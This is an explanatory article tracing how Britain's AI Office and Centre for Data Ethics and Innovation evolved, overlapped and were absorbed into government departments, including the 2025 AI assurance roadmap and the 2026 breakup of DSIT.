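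Ministers announced two main measures with the 2025 roadmap. An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund would pay for new methods in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, and a consortium would lay the "building blocks for a future AI assurance profession", according to a statement on the UK Parliament website. The fund is equal to about 1% of the market's value in 2024. It should help firms develop new services, but the government said many customers did not yet see why they should buy existing ones.

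Compared with the CDEI's 2021 aims, the results are mixed. The CDEI published its assurance guide. The UK government had promised the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, for autumn 2022, and it opened that October. In December 2023, international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard of the kind the CDEI had named as one of its highest priorities. The white paper included assurance, but a year late.

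The government was still working on demand and on the profession in 2025. The CDEI had said in 2021 that it was too early to choose a model for the profession, and had promised a forum to examine the options. The 2025 consortium had a similar purpose, so there cannot have been much progress in between. The CDEI called the market "nascent" in 2021, and the AI minister, Feryal Clark, still used that word in the foreword to the 2025 roadmap.

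Clark looked ahead to 2035 and did not repeat the five-year target, which had about 15 months left. The foreword also did not mention the CDEI, the 2021 roadmap or the independent researchers who had been one of the CDEI's six priorities. The government had narrowed its attention to firms that sell assurance.

### Can assurance work if it is voluntary?

The main objection to the British approach is that none of these measures requires anyone to buy assurance. If a company can choose whether to have an audit, what the audit covers and who carries it out, it will tend to buy the checks that make it look good.

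The CDEI itself warned that developers' and buyers' commercial interests conflicted with reliable assurance, and that companies might use selective checks for "ethics washing", improving their reputation without making their systems more trustworthy. It proposed defining what companies had to check across the full range of risks and holding them to it, but left open whether the law should do this.

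The comparison with accountancy strengthens the objection. British law requires larger companies to have their accounts audited, so auditors do not have to persuade each client that an audit is worthwhile. The CDEI took the structure of the audit from accountancy, but the government never added the legal duty that creates much of the demand.

The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells criticised the light-touch policy more broadly in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, particularly as it applied to AI in public services, and described Britain as "swimming against the tide".

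In 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport replied that AI was changing too quickly for rigid requirements, that a fixed list of risks would soon date, and that unnecessary rules could hold back innovation. It saw no need for legislation yet but did not rule it out. The CDEI added that a government that acts too early may require too little. Ministers also considered a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but it would have applied to regulators, not to companies that build or buy AI. The government discussed this duty in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation.

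The reply is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules in 2022, but a weaker one against requiring some independent check on high-risk uses such as recruitment and leaving regulators to update the details. Still, a legal duty would mainly solve the problem of weak demand for checks. A compulsory audit can be a poor one, especially where nobody has agreed what to measure. The CDEI's examples of failure came from industries with plenty of outside checking: Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests, and credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

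*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, November 2026) proposed raising demand for assurance without a general legal duty, by having the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, support the industry. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become a common standard and lower costs for new firms. The institute could also help set assurance requirements for government purchasing, especially for critical infrastructure, and UKAS could then certify firms that met them. The government would be these firms' first customer, and certification would help them win private customers.

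This would address the lack of customers and agreed tests, and give UKAS a role close to the one the CDEI had in mind in 2021. But the institute is a security research body, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its remit. Software for testing advanced models may also be of limited help in deciding whether an employer's shortlist is fair.

The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its access is voluntary and can easily be interrupted. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. An auditor with few clients and no government backing would be much less likely to persuade a reluctant developer to share its model.

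## Overlap between the two bodies and their absorption into departments

The House of Lords and others warned about duplication in 2018, before either body had done much. By 2021 the Office and the CDEI could both claim responsibility for guidance for public bodies, support for regulators, technical standards and the monitoring of AI's risks. In the first three areas, another organisation eventually took the lead.

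### Where both bodies had a claim

In 2019 the Office and the Government Digital Service (GDS) published a guide to using AI in the public sector, while the CDEI was still gathering evidence on how councils and police forces used algorithms. Neither the Office nor the CDEI was in charge of the government's own use of AI. In February 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport told the Lords that this was the responsibility of GDS, which then answered to a Cabinet Office minister. The department said GDS would also look for a way to make public bodies more open about their algorithms, working with "the leading organisations in the field", which it did not name. The Central Digital and Data Office later took on this transparency work with the CDEI's help.

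The main forum for regulators was the working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, which included the Office, the CDEI and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the same reply, the department said that a special sub-group would identify gaps in regulation, consider regulators' training needs and make recommendations. The ICO would chair the sub-group, and its members would include the Office, the CDEI, the Alan Turing Institute and key regulators.

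The CDEI was to advise DCMS and the Office on the AI Standards Hub, but the Turing Institute led the hub when it opened in 2022.

Risk monitoring was the only area that no third organisation took over. The CDEI published its AI Barometer in June 2020 and had a planned role in monitoring AI, while the National AI Strategy of September 2021 gave the Office the job of coordinating work on long-term risks. This was probably the closest the two bodies came to doing the same job, although the Office was meant to look further ahead.

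### The Lords return to the subject

In December 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee followed up the 2018 report with *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. It commended the government for setting up "a considered range of bodies" to advise it on AI, but complained about coordination, which it said "must start at the top". It wanted a Cabinet committee to oversee the direction of AI policy and the use of data by national and local government. This committee would first commission a five-year AI strategy, including a review of whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

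The Lords also gave the two bodies different jobs. The CDEI would write national standards for ethical AI, with two frameworks. One would cover the development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and the other would cover its use by policymakers and businesses. The ICO would prepare a training course for regulators by July 2021, with advice from the CDEI, the Office and the Turing Institute. The Office would monitor how many regulators took it up.

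This split was sensible because ethical standards suited a body with an independent board, while a unit inside government was better placed to follow up with regulators about training. It would also have restored some of the rule-writing role that ministers had removed from the CDEI's terms of reference in 2018.

Ministers from DCMS and BEIS jointly signed the February 2021 reply and accepted none of these Lords recommendations as written. On national standards, they pointed to existing guidance and said they were still considering what the CDEI's functions should be, but did not say they were reviewing the Office's. They said a training course might follow from the sub-group's work, but regulators would track its uptake themselves and report to the working group. On the Cabinet committee, they said only that a national AI strategy, which they were still considering, would look at governance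 at that level.

According to the reply, ministers in DCMS and BEIS shared responsibility for AI policy and for encouraging businesses to use AI, while GDS dealt with its use across government. The two ministers presented this as a strength, because they wanted every department to understand what AI could do for its own work. That is a fair argument for spreading expertise, but it leaves open who decides when departments disagree.

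By the time the Lords debated the report on 25 May 2022, the government had published a national strategy but had not agreed to a Cabinet committee. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the original AI committee, called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on", according to Hansard (2022), the official record of Parliament. He also paid tribute to the Office and its outgoing director, Sana Khareghani. But he recalled that the follow-up report had urged ministers to put the CDEI on a statutory footing, and he still wanted "a government mechanism for co-ordination and compliance at the highest level".

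His examples were mostly about compliance. The CDDO and the CDEI had produced a transparency standard, but he saw nothing to make central or local government follow it, and he thought the Home Office was "still a law unto itself". The Office had also helped write guidelines on buying AI, but the Procurement Bill then before Parliament contained nothing relevant to them. Public bodies could ignore both documents, but the Office and the CDEI had not given them conflicting instructions in either case.

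There is good evidence that the two bodies overlapped, but the Lords' recommendations, the ministers' reply and Clement-Jones's speech describe no disputes between them and cite no official, auditor or academic who had seen one. Civil servants seldom air disagreements in public documents, so a private dispute might have left no trace.

### One department and two lost names

In February 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created DSIT, which brought science and digital policy together. The Office now had one parent department instead of two, and the CDEI joined it there soon afterwards. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, said that the CDEI was still part of DCMS at the end of March 2023.

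Once the two bodies shared a department, there was less reason to keep them separate. The Office had been distinctive partly because it belonged to two departments, and the CDEI largely because of its advisory board, which it lost in 2023. After that, DSIT had two teams of civil servants working on how Britain should use AI responsibly.

The government dropped both names on 6 February 2024, when it published its response to the white paper consultation. The Office became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate. According to UKAuthority, a public sector technology news site, the secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, told Parliament that DSIT was dropping the Office's branding because AI had become central to the department's wider work. This is a good reason for DSIT's own organisation, but it is less relevant to the Office's other job of coordinating AI policy between departments, where a name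 that outsiders recognised was probably useful. The Office's old web page, *Office for Artificial Intelligence*, is now a short notice that refers readers to DSIT.

The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), a name that the government said would "more accurately reflect its mission". *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) described that mission as developing tools and techniques to help companies and public bodies adopt AI responsibly.

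The announcement did not explain why "ethics" was dropped from the name. One could object that ethics is partly a way of deciding whether to pursue adoption. A unit with "adoption" in its name sounds less likely to tell a department not to use an algorithm at all. UKAuthority's report quoted nobody making this criticism, but Marion Oswald, the former board member, had hoped five months earlier that the CDEI would keep its distinct identity.

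Murray disagreed in October 2025, saying that the rebrand had not changed the CDEI's remit, although its functions had evolved between 2018 and 2025. This is partly fair. The CDEI had been moving from formal reviews to practical projects since 2021, so the new name described its work better. But the unchanged remit offers little reassurance, because the CDEI had lost its board before the rebrand. Ethics did remain a listed ministerial duty. The government page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* lists "AI transparency and ethics" among the responsibilities of a post that Feryal Clark held from 2024 to 2025.

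The renamed unit was smaller than the CDEI had been at its height. In March 2024 Lopez told Parliament that it had 31 staff and was recruiting for eight more posts. The CDEI had reported 46 staff in 2021, so the RTA would have been 15% smaller even with every vacancy filled. Murray later said the unit had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of that month.

### The RTA's work divided

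The RTA lasted less than a year. In July 2024 the new Labour government decided to move GDS, the CDDO and the Incubator for AI (which builds AI tools for public services) from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Clark (2024) referred MPs to the prime minister's statement of 24 July on the change. The RTA was now in the same department as the officials who had worked with it on algorithmic transparency. By January 2025 DSIT had merged the CDDO into an expanded GDS and set up an AI Opportunities Unit. It then divided the RTA's staff among these two teams and a third that worked on digital inclusion.

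The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), a farewell blog post of 22 January, said the aim was to put specialists "close to work to drive adoption". For public sector work, this was a reasonable way to end an overlap, since the CDDO had its own data ethics team and the RTA's specialists now worked alongside it in GDS.

One drawback was that the CDEI's public attitudes researchers, whose work had informed its advice on bias and transparency, were now in a different team from both the assurance specialists and the transparency specialists. Another was that these specialists now worked in teams whose main purpose was to get more people and organisations to use digital technology, which added to the CDEI's existing difficulty in criticising projects from the inside.

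In the same post, the RTA said that GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. Ten months earlier, Lopez had told Parliament that the RTA would not get an advisory board.

It is hard to tell whether the work grew or shrank after the split, because Murray gave no staff numbers for the work in its new locations. In one answer, he named GDS as one of the places where DSIT had "embedded" the RTA's main areas of work. The next day, in his answer about staff, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the RTA's functions and those of GDS. He may have meant that no single team in GDS matched the old unit.

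Assurance remained the most visible part. In September 2025, DSIT published its assurance roadmap, which Clark (2025), in *Written Statements*, presented as building on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for using AI to promote growth. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, DSIT convened the consortium to develop an assurance profession, but BCS, which is outside government, leads it.

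### The end of DSIT

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT and divided its work between three departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of industry, culture and public services. Donelan had given a similar reason for dropping the Office's name in 2024, that AI was too central to DSIT's work to need its own office.

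The table shows where the work of the two former bodies had gone by January 2025 and what is known about it since July 2026.

| Work | By January 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and policy, once the Office's | AI Policy Directorate, DSIT | Overall strategy in the Cabinet Office; growth, innovation and infrastructure in the business department |
| Responsible use of AI and data in the public sector, including algorithmic transparency | GDS, DSIT | GDS is in DCMS; the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption in the civil service |
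| AI assurance | AI Opportunities Unit, DSIT | Unclear |
| Manchester Prize, a government prize for AI innovation | AI Opportunities Unit, DSIT | Unclear |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team, DSIT | DCMS has a Digital Inclusion and Skills team, but it is unclear whether the researchers are in it |

Ministers were slow to give details. Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reported on 6 August that Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee on science and technology, had written to the three secretaries of state. She asked them to say by 21 August whether a list published in the press of where DSIT's teams would go was accurate. UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a letter from the ministers dated 8 September, 18 days after that deadline.

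*Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had still not decided where to place a "small number of policy areas" and that some staff did not know where they would work. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade would handle AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would be responsible for the AI Security Institute and for introducing AI across the civil service. *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (MLex, 2026) said that ministers expected to settle the remaining transfers by the end of September.

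These accounts do not make clear where the assurance and data ethics teams went. The data ethics specialists probably moved to DCMS with the rest of GDS. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart from September, shows a government chief AI officer and a government chief data officer within GDS, but no data ethics team. The chart covers only senior management, so a small team could still exist below that level. It also lists a "Digital Strategy and Assurance" group, but this may well check departments' own technology projects rather than deal with the market for AI assurance.

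It is less clear which department took on the assurance team. The business department seems most likely, because it took over AI growth and the team had been part of the AI Opportunities Unit. If so, two departments would have to cooperate to carry out Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal that the AI Security Institute should support the assurance industry.

The Office wrote the white paper on AI regulation, but responsibility for regulation now appears to lie with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who works for both the prime minister's office and the business department. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote from the Cabinet Office to answer questions about regulation from the chair of the Commons business committee, and said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

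Dunlop called the abolition a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation. Dunlop also pointed out that neither of Narayan's two departments contains GDS, which now includes the Incubator for AI. The minister responsible for AI therefore has no direct control over the team that builds AI tools for government.

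Dunlop described most of the change as a return to how things were before DSIT, but this is only partly true of AI. In 2021 DCMS and BEIS were responsible for AI policy, and GDS was in the Cabinet Office. Now the Cabinet Office is responsible for overall AI strategy, and GDS is in DCMS.

The Lords had wanted coordination to start at the top, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, under Lord Vallance, comes closer to that than anything ministers offered in 2021. Onwurah saw merit in spreading technology policy across government, though she feared it would become fragmented. Dunlop doubted that moving AI to the centre would by itself speed up its use in public services, because GDS had struggled to modernise them when it was in the Cabinet Office.

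By October at least one responsibility was still uncertain. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) is a letter of 13 October in which Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, asked DCMS which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. She was one of the two ministers who signed the February 2021 reply defending shared responsibility for AI.
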